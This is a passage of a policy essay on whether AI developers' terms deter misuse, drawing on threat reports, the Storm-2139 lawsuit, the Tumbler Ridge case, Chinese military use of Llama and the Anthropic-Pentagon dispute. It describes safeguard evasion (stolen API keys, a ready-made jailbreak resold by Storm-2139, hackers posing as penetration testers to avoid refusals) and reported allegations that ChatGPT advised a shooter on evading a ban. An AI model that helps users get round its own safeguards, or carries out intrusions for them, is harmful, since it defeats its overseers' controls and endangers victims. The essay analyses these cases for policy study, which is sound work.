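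It is much harder to show that the threat of a penalty caused any of this compliance. IBM had no wish to do evil, so its letters can't show that the licence deterred it from doing so. Scale did want the forbidden use, but it may have had permission. The matter would be settled by finding a company that wanted to break a restriction, believed it could, and gave up the plan because of the possible penalty. Such a company has no reason to publicise its decision, and its lawyers' advice is normally confidential.

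The licences of some Llama versions exclude European firms, which might let researchers test whether licences deter companies. A German software company wants those models for the same ordinary purposes as an American one, so if it goes without them, a reluctance to do harm can't be the reason. Researchers could compare how often European and American firms use the restricted versions, and how often they use the versions open to both. A gap that appeared only for the restricted versions would suggest that the licence had kept European firms away. Researchers would still have to ask the firms whether they had feared Meta, feared European regulators or just followed the rule.

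## Criminals and anonymous users

Stallman considered a licence clause against fraud superfluous where fraud is already a crime, and the same is true of a hosted supplier's policy. Someone who uses a chatbot to run a romance scam already risks prison, and if that hasn't deterred them, the risk of losing an account is unlikely to.

A hypothetical example shows how little the contract adds to criminal law as a deterrent. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $10,000 from a scam, puts the chance of prison at 1 percent, and would give up $300,000 to avoid the sentence. The expected criminal penalty is $3,000, so the fraudster goes ahead. To sue, the supplier would first have to find someone who used a false or stolen name and may be in a country whose courts won't help. If the fraudster puts the chance of being found and sued at 0.1 percent and owns $5,000, the lawsuit adds $5 to the expected penalty.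 Losing five $20 accounts adds another $100. The total is $3,105, less than a third of the expected gain.

The supplier could deter the fraudster more by giving its records to the police. If this raised the chance of prison to 4 percent, that risk alone would cost the fraudster $12,000, more than the scam would earn. But the extra deterrence would come from criminal law, whether or not a court would enforce the supplier's terms.

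### Whom the suppliers have caught

Since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024, OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its policies, including networks engaged in scams, hacking and covert influence operations. The fraud networks in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

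The most detailed figures concern hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of these users had Claude help them develop malware. The paper also scored how much risk each user posed with the model's help. The share who posed at least a medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. OpenAI sometimes gives less detail. It did not disclose how many accounts were behind two operations it reported in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

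Some of the banned users hardly tried to hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write adverts for a fake dating service and messages to its victims. The scammers also used it for office work, such as translating between supervisors and staff and estimating how much more money they could take from each victim. A few users told ChatGPT that they worked in scams, and at least one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. OpenAI thinks the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though its evidence was mainly what the scammers had typed.

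People who feared OpenAI probably would not have told its chatbot this. They may have assumed that nobody was reading, or they may not have cared about losing the account. An operation that tracks how much it expects to take from each victim can weigh risks against gains. It may be deterrable in principle, but closing its accounts does it too little harm.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that was probably in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet. Its users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine anyone's circumstances. But if gangs were forcing some of the users to work, the threat of a closed account could not have made them stop, and the bosses who could have stopped the scam may never have opened an account.

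Other criminals steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at a customer's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks. A stolen key lowers p because the activity appears under the customer's name, and it lowers S because the thief loses nothing they paid for when the supplier cancels the key.

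The threat of suspension might still make customers more careful with their keys. Many stolen keys come from legitimate users who accidentally left them in apps or public code, and a company that could lose its service over a leaked key has a reason to guard it. The supplier's terms would then make keys harder to steal, even though they would not deter the thieves themselves.

Bans also don't always last. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned after an earlier disruption. Many of the people OpenAI catches use several companies' models, so losing one account may only slow them down. After banning the Poipet network, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return, but it did not say whether they had tried.

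### Why the bans can't measure deterrence

These reports leave out people who were deterred, so the number of bans could be the same whether the terms deterred many people or none. If 1,000 people consider using a model for fraud, the terms deter 900, and the supplier catches half of the rest, it bans 50 people. If only 100 people consider it, the terms deter none, and the supplier again catches half, it also bans 50.

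The people in the reports aren't a random sample of those who went ahead, either. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable or novel rather than typical. Guru and colleagues picked their 832 accounts because they knew enough about each one to classify the user's techniques. Suppliers probably catch careless criminals more often than careful ones, since someone who claims to be a scammer is easier to spot than someone who only asks for translations. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp, and might otherwise have missed the scam.

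Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risky users.

The reports show that some organised criminals use hosted models despite the terms and the monitoring behind them. They contain almost no information about marginal users.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

A lawsuit is a greater threat than a ban, and Microsoft's case against the group it calls Storm-2139 is the best test so far of whether a lawsuit can deter organised abusers. According to TechTarget, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were using stolen keys to access its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The group bypassed the safeguards and resold access, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

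Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia that December. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft did not know who they were or where they lived. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation, and the company used the case to gather more information about the group. In February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to the police in several countries.

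A supplier with enough money and time can identify some anonymous users. Microsoft took about seven months after discovering the stolen keys to name four people. Even if it won a judgment against someone in Iran, it might not be able to collect any money.

The lawsuit worried some members of the group. They speculated online about who the defendants were and what might happen to them, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' personal information. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact".

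Informing on a rival is good evidence that the lawsuit raised the risk these people perceived, but weaker evidence that they stopped, because an informant may hope to escape punishment and carry on. Some customers surely lost access when Microsoft seized the website, but that incapacitated them rather than deterred them. To show deterrence, Microsoft would need to show that abuse fell among people who still had the means to continue, and its announcement gives no such figures.

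The risk to an ordinary customer of such a group may have remained tiny. One of the emails to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single service for reselling access had more than 3,500 users, though the sender was accusing other people of crimes and may have exaggerated. If the number is right, the six people Microsoft said it had identified equal about one for every 580 users, and Microsoft was mainly pursuing the people who built and ran the tools.

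Microsoft's well-publicised lawsuit against Storm-2139 did not end the trade in stolen access to AI models. By 2026, Anthropic was describing several criminal groups whose only aim was to steal such access, and brokers who resold it. These groups were stealing from a different supplier's customers and may never have heard of Storm-2139, so the lawsuit may still have deterred people from abusing Microsoft's own service.

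The case also provides little evidence about contracts. Microsoft accused the group of breaking US law as well as its acceptable use policy, and people who got in with a customer's key may never have accepted that policy. Microsoft would have had much less basis for legal action if the group had used their own accounts and broken only the terms.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Fraudsters and people who sell stolen access want money, so a large enough penalty might stop them. A penalty is much less likely to stop someone planning a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and sibling at home, then an educator and five students, and then herself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "misuses of our models in furtherance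 of violent activities".

OpenAI considered telling the police at the time but decided she had not met its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company also said that reporting too many users could cause distress and raise privacy concerns. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some wanted to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*.

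She got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister that she had evaded its systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company found the second account only after the police had named her.

In the p × S test, p was high because OpenAI had detected the breach and penalized it, but S was close to zero because she could replace the account. Raising S would probably not have helped, since someone prepared to die in an attack has little reason to fear a lawsuit or even prison. Closing the account could have protected people only if it had cut her off from something she needed, or if OpenAI had also alerted someone who could intervene. Even a call to the police might not have been enough, since they already knew of her mental health problems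 and had once removed guns from the home, which were later returned.

Later accounts of her chats are more alarming but harder to check. In September 2026, Mother Jones magazine published what it said were her conversations with ChatGPT. The journalist, Follman (2026), also told the story for the Canadian site The Tyee in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article did not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that Follman was still trying to get answers from OpenAI.

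MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) repeats a claim that ChatGPT gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a further allegation that it advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories. If the first claim is true, OpenAI's own product helped her get around the company's rules, and the threat of a ban may have changed how she used the chatbot without changing what she used it for, like the warning banners that shortened hackers' visits but did not keep them out.

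We can't tell from one case how violent people usually respond to a ban. Most people who write about violence never attack anyone, and nobody would report on a user who dropped a planned attack because of a ban. The case does show that a supplier can detect a dangerous user, penalise her and still not deter her.

After the shooting, OpenAI promised to get better at recognising banned users who return, strengthen its rules on contacting the police, and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. These measures are meant to stop dangerous users or bring in someone who can, and they would be useful even if no user feared OpenAI.

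### Capable models without restrictions

A criminal who does fear a supplier's penalties can use a model that has no restrictions. Google used to restrict what people did with Gemma, its family of open-weight models, and its *Gemma Terms of Use* required anyone who passed the models on to include the restrictions as an enforceable provision. But according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), it released the latest version under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. That licence lets people use the model for any purpose, though the criminal law still applies.

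Gemma 4, DeepSeek's R1 and several of Alibaba's models come without use restrictions, so someone who runs one of them at home faces no contractual penalty for misusing it. According to Techzine's *Google launches Gemma 4 with a broad licensing model*, the largest version of Gemma 4 ranked third among open models on one public leaderboard, and the family can run on devices from small gadgets to workstations.

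Suppose the fraudster from the start of this section could make $9,000 with a free model, compared with $10,000 with the hosted one.

| Fraudster's choice | Expected takings | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, supplier bans accounts and might sue | $10,000 | $3,105 | $6,895 |
| Hosted model, supplier also gives its records to the police | $10,000 | $12,105 | –$2,105 |
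| Free model on the fraudster's own computer | $9,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

The hosted model is worth $1,000 more to the fraudster than the free one, so B is $1,000. The supplier's own penalties add only $105, so the fraudster keeps using the hosted model. If the supplier starts giving its records to the police, the fraudster moves to the free model. The supplier has then deterred a breach of its terms, but the victims still lose $9,000, down from $10,000.

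This example assumes that the free model is nearly as good, and criminals' behaviour suggests that for some purposes it isn't. People would not bother to steal and resell access to Claude if a free download served them equally well. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways, without success, to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Some criminals may also lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves.

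A larger gap between the best hosted models and the free ones raises B, which makes criminals harder to deter. It also makes keeping them out by other means, such as refusals and identity checks, more valuable, because they can do less harm with the free models. As free models improve, both effects shrink, and the fraudster's move in the table becomes a better guide to what most criminals would do.

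### Opportunists

The criminals in the threat reports are probably among the most determined. The adverts warning people who searched for booter services seem to have stopped the growth in attacks, and many customers of those services were teenagers. Some people who misuse AI are probably just as casual. Storm-2139's customers bought a ready-made way around the safeguards, presumably because they couldn't or didn't want to find one themselves. The least committed of them may well have given up when Microsoft seized the website.

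Deterring unskilled people may also matter more than it used to. Guru and colleagues found that more low- and mid-skill users were getting Claude's help with attacks already under way, rather than just with preparation. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. Claude graded the users' skill, so the measure is rough, but the finding fits Anthropic's earlier case of the ransomware seller with only basic coding skills.

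But a person with little skill is not necessarily a marginal user. The ransomware seller probably gained more from Claude than an expert would have, because an expert could have written the code alone. Refusals and account checks might stop such a person, who doesn't know how to get past them, but the threat of a penalty might not, because the person has so much to gain from the model.

Contractual penalties are more likely to deter someone who is tempted by a small gain and uses their own account, such as an employee who wants a chatbot to fake a $50 receipt for an expenses claim but would hate to lose years of saved work. The employee would also be committing fraud, but is closer to the marginal users in the Australian trials, and a short, well-timed warning might be enough to deter them.

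Beginners face obstacles even on the black market. Anthropic describes one group that offered discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also installed software that stole customers' login details, which it sold to other resellers. An opportunist who hears about such schemes may have more reason to fear the seller than to fear Anthropic.

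## State programmes, foreign and domestic

Unlike most criminals, a foreign army or intelligence service that breaks an AI developer's terms has no reason to fear the police, because its own government wants the work done. But governments also buy models openly, and a ministry that wants a supplier's help has to agree terms with it.

### Suing a foreign army

For a foreign military, S in the p × S test is close to zero. American courts generally can't hear claims against foreign states. The main exception covers commercial activity, and courts look at the nature of an act rather than its purpose. A developer could therefore argue that an army that downloads a model and accepts the licence is acting like any other user. Even if that argument succeeded, the developer could collect damages only from property that the state uses for business in the United States, and American law exempts military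 property from seizure.

WhatsApp avoided this problem by suing NSO Group, a private company, rather than the governments that used its spyware. A military research institute is part of the state, so suing it would mean suing a government.

The developer is also unlikely to find out about a breach, since military work is usually secret. And a state with capable models of its own can use those instead.

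### What Chinese military researchers have published

Some military researchers publish their work openly. In June 2024, a paper by six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Reuters) that some of the six worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. ChatBIT was meant to process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

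Meta's policy prohibited military use, and a Meta director told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The researchers had published their names, their employers and the model they used, so Meta did not have to detect the violation. Meta's criticism in the press is the only publicly known consequence they faced. Days after the Reuters report, Meta lifted the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

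ChatBIT may have had little military value. The researchers claimed that it outperformed some models about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called a drop in the ocean next to the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used to train most such models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT was built on Llama 2, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens, and the dialogues only had to adapt it to military subjects. But they probably couldn't make it much more capable than Llama 2 already was.

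Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, who used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming an enemy's electronics from the air. Another paper described using Llama to help the police process data. Both uses are hard to reconcile with Meta's ban on military work or with its stated aims, and there is no sign that either group feared Meta.

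Researchers can also exploit American models they can't download through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, July 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed more than 60 of the papers, according to the full report carried by NDTV.

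Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Fear of leaking secrets would have kept the unit from relying on OpenAI's service even if OpenAI had welcomed military customers. Once the unit had its own model, losing the OpenAI account would have done it little harm.

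Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that helps monitor social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access in China or to companies that Beijing controls, so the researchers presumably hid their location or used an intermediary.

The 80 papers and patents do not necessarily represent 80 breaches, because distillation is a common technique and distilling a Chinese model does not break an American company's terms. Reuters' account of two of the most obviously military papers mentions no American model. One, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, described shrinking an image-processing model to run on drones. The other described a target-recognition model that the Academy of Military Science ran on tactical hardware in simulated operations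 at sea.

The papers also don't show which systems Chinese forces use. Academics have reasons to exaggerate what their prototypes can do, and the PLA may keep its most useful systems out of journals. A distilled model acquires only some of the original's abilities. Still, researchers who named a forbidden model in a published paper can't have been very worried about how its developer would respond.

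### Models made in China

Chinese forces increasingly have access to good domestic models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders it had seen from that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also unveiled a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously. This evidence consists of purchase requests and a seller's claims, so it does not prove that a working system is in the field.

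DeepSeek's licence for its original V3 model prohibited military use, much as Meta's did. The tenders may refer to R1 or other models without that restriction, so we can't tell whether the PLA ignored it. If the PLA did, DeepSeek would have had to ask a Chinese court to enforce a contract against the Chinese military. Stallman saw the same difficulty in a clause against torture.

### An espionage campaign on a hosted model

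At least one group of state hackers apparently preferred an American model, although Chinese ones were available. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

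The hackers claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, evidently because they worried that Claude would refuse to help. They showed less sign of worrying about a ban. Anthropic banned their accounts during an investigation that lasted about ten days, but by then they had already broken into some of the targets.

Anthropic's account rests on its own records, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check. China denied involvement. If Anthropic is right about who the hackers were, losing a few accounts was a trivial penalty for a government. But the hackers' choice of Claude suggests that the alternatives were worse for this job, so the ban may have made their next campaign harder. That effect would be incapacitation rather than deterrence, and it would not depend on whether Anthropic's terms forbade hacking.

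### A government that has to sign

The best evidence about a state customer comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The platform companies accepted a usage policy looser than the public one. By January 2026 this policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance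 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. For deterrence, Claude Gov was therefore more like a downloaded open-weight model than an ordinary hosted one. If the Pentagon had secretly broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

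A lawsuit would not have been much of a threat either. Companies can sue the US government for breach of contract, but they usually win money rather than an order to stop, and Anthropic would have struggled to put a dollar value on the surveillance of other people. Where it had supplied Claude through a contractor, it might have had to sue the contractor instead.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the same two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

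A contract with such a clause forbids almost nothing that the law doesn't already forbid, and Anthropic did not think the law was enough. In emails to the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic, which had built and tested Claude, did not believe it was reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks on its own, when a mistake could be so grave.

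According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman Sean Parnell noted is illegal, or in AI weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was mainly about who should decide which uses were allowed. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, it had little to gain from breaking the terms, so the lack of a proven breach is not evidence that the terms deterred one.

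The Pentagon worried that a supplier might interfere with a military operation. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the use of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation had made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed requiring the Pentagon to call the company in real time for any exception to the two restrictions.

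On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

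Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Agencies that depended on Claude, including the Pentagon, would have up to six months to replace it.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. By OpenAI's account, the contract allowed all lawful purposes and based its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud and keep control of the software that enforces its safety rules. In a staff memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

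Whether he was right depends on details that outsiders can't check, such as whether OpenAI can see enough of the Pentagon's requests to recognise a forbidden one. But a supplier that runs the model itself can refuse a request or withdraw the service, so OpenAI's approach could give it a power that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. After what happened to Anthropic, though, OpenAI might not dare to use it.

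### Who was deterring whom

By the end of February, the Pentagon was the one making threats. Deterrence research suggests that Hegseth's threat should have worked well, because the penalty was severe, close to certain and due to take effect within days. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation.

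Anthropic still refused, either because it valued the two restrictions more than that money or because it expected the real loss to be smaller. Both explanations are plausible. Amodei said that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and a reputation for keeping its word may help Anthropic a lot with other customers and its own staff. Anthropic might also have expected the courts to reduce the loss, and the government later argued that the company's valuation had since risen.

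The threat may have more effect on companies that have not yet been in Anthropic's position. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and those suppliers have now seen that raising them can harm a company.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March over the Pentagon's designations of the company under two laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures except the designation under the 2018 law, which only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reluctant to manage how the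 military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

| Law | Whom it covers | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, a defence procurement law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

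Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin found it hard to believe that Michael thought he was negotiating with a saboteur. She also held that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

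The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude under the 2018 law by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might fail to engage, because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

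This answers part of Lin's reasoning. Anthropic could not interfere with a model it had already delivered, but the Pentagon would want newer versions, and Anthropic would train those. In Lin's court, the government had also shifted from the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off to arguing that it might send an altered update. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. Testing should catch a model that openly refuses a whole class of tasks, but it might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

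Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for a company that is open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the government's demands and risking the same label.

The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws, and the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. They also disagree about the government's motive. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority thought it had done so because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority's version is probably more worrying for other suppliers, since a company can keep its criticism to itself but can't sell to the Pentagon without agreeing terms.

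Supporters of the government say that an army can't depend on a supplier that may change its mind. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that provides something essential while reserving control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker reason to label this one a security risk. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the May hearing, arguing that a government unhappy with the model could simply not buy it (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The majority answered that Claude was also built into contractors' work, and that examining every use would have been slow and uncertain.

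On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the September ruling, which stands for now. Its petition argues that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

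### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft withdrew some services from a foreign state customer, and the US government did not punish it. In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, the company announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

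Microsoft discovered this in a second review, which it said the Guardian's reporting had prompted. That review relied on Microsoft's own business records, not on monitoring of the unit. Microsoft doesn't normally read what customers store, and in May 2025, after an earlier review, it had said that it found no evidence of a breach by the ministry. A government customer estimating p should therefore consider its own leaks more than the supplier's software.

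According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre before the result came, within days of the August report. Intelligence sources said that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. If the sources were right, the surveillance continued and Microsoft's terms only changed where the recordings were kept. The terms had not deterred the unit from starting either, though the prospect of losing the service may have made it leave sooner.

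### The power to stop supplying

Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic asked a court to enforce its use restrictions against a government. Anthropic went to court only to defend itself after refusing to drop its restrictions. Microsoft's restriction had an effect because Microsoft ran the computers and could turn the service off. Anthropic's restrictions mattered to the Pentagon because Anthropic could refuse to sign the next contract or train the next model in a way the Pentagon disliked. Michael complained that the software might stop working, and he does not seem to have worried about paying damages.

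As with businesses, this power weakens when the customer can easily switch suppliers. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data in days, and the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours of dropping Anthropic.

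## Whose misuse could cause a catastrophe

Use restrictions could prevent most forbidden uses of AI and still do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate use that could kill or harm people on a very large scale. Few people want to cause such harm, and only some of them could. The restrictions lower the risk of a catastrophe only if some of the people who both want to cause one and could do so care about an AI developer's terms.

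Most research on who those people are concerns biological weapons, because a disease can spread far beyond anyone an attacker could reach directly.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines whether the many actors with few resources pose a greater threat than the small number with a lot. It models a biological attack as a chain of steps from intention to release, all of which an actor must complete. In the model, the chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The steps are independent, so the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step.

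They found that if an attack did occur, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As a simplified illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 weak actors, each with a 10 percent chance of getting through any given step, and 10 strong actors, each with a 90 percent chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes among 10 strong actors |
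|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

With five steps, nearly all the danger comes from the strong actors, but with three, more of it comes from the weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson's full model shows the same pattern, and when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step limits who succeeds more than any other.

A hosted model that refuses to help with weapons adds a step, while a contract term adds none for someone who ignores it. If weak actors got past the refusal 10 percent of the time and strong ones 90 percent, the four-step row would apply again instead of the three-step row.

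In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Michael Montague argues that one step is vastly harder than the rest, because nobody can calculate how a new organism will spread outside the laboratory, which depends mostly on the environment. He concludes that only a well-resourced actor who meant to do harm could cause a global catastrophe. His argument is theoretical because there is little data on what an attacker could do with modern biotechnology. He also describes Sandberg and Nelson as placing most of the danger with biohackers and graduate students, which is the opposite of their result.

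By contrast, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced people. It argues that many would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and that AI might make it so.

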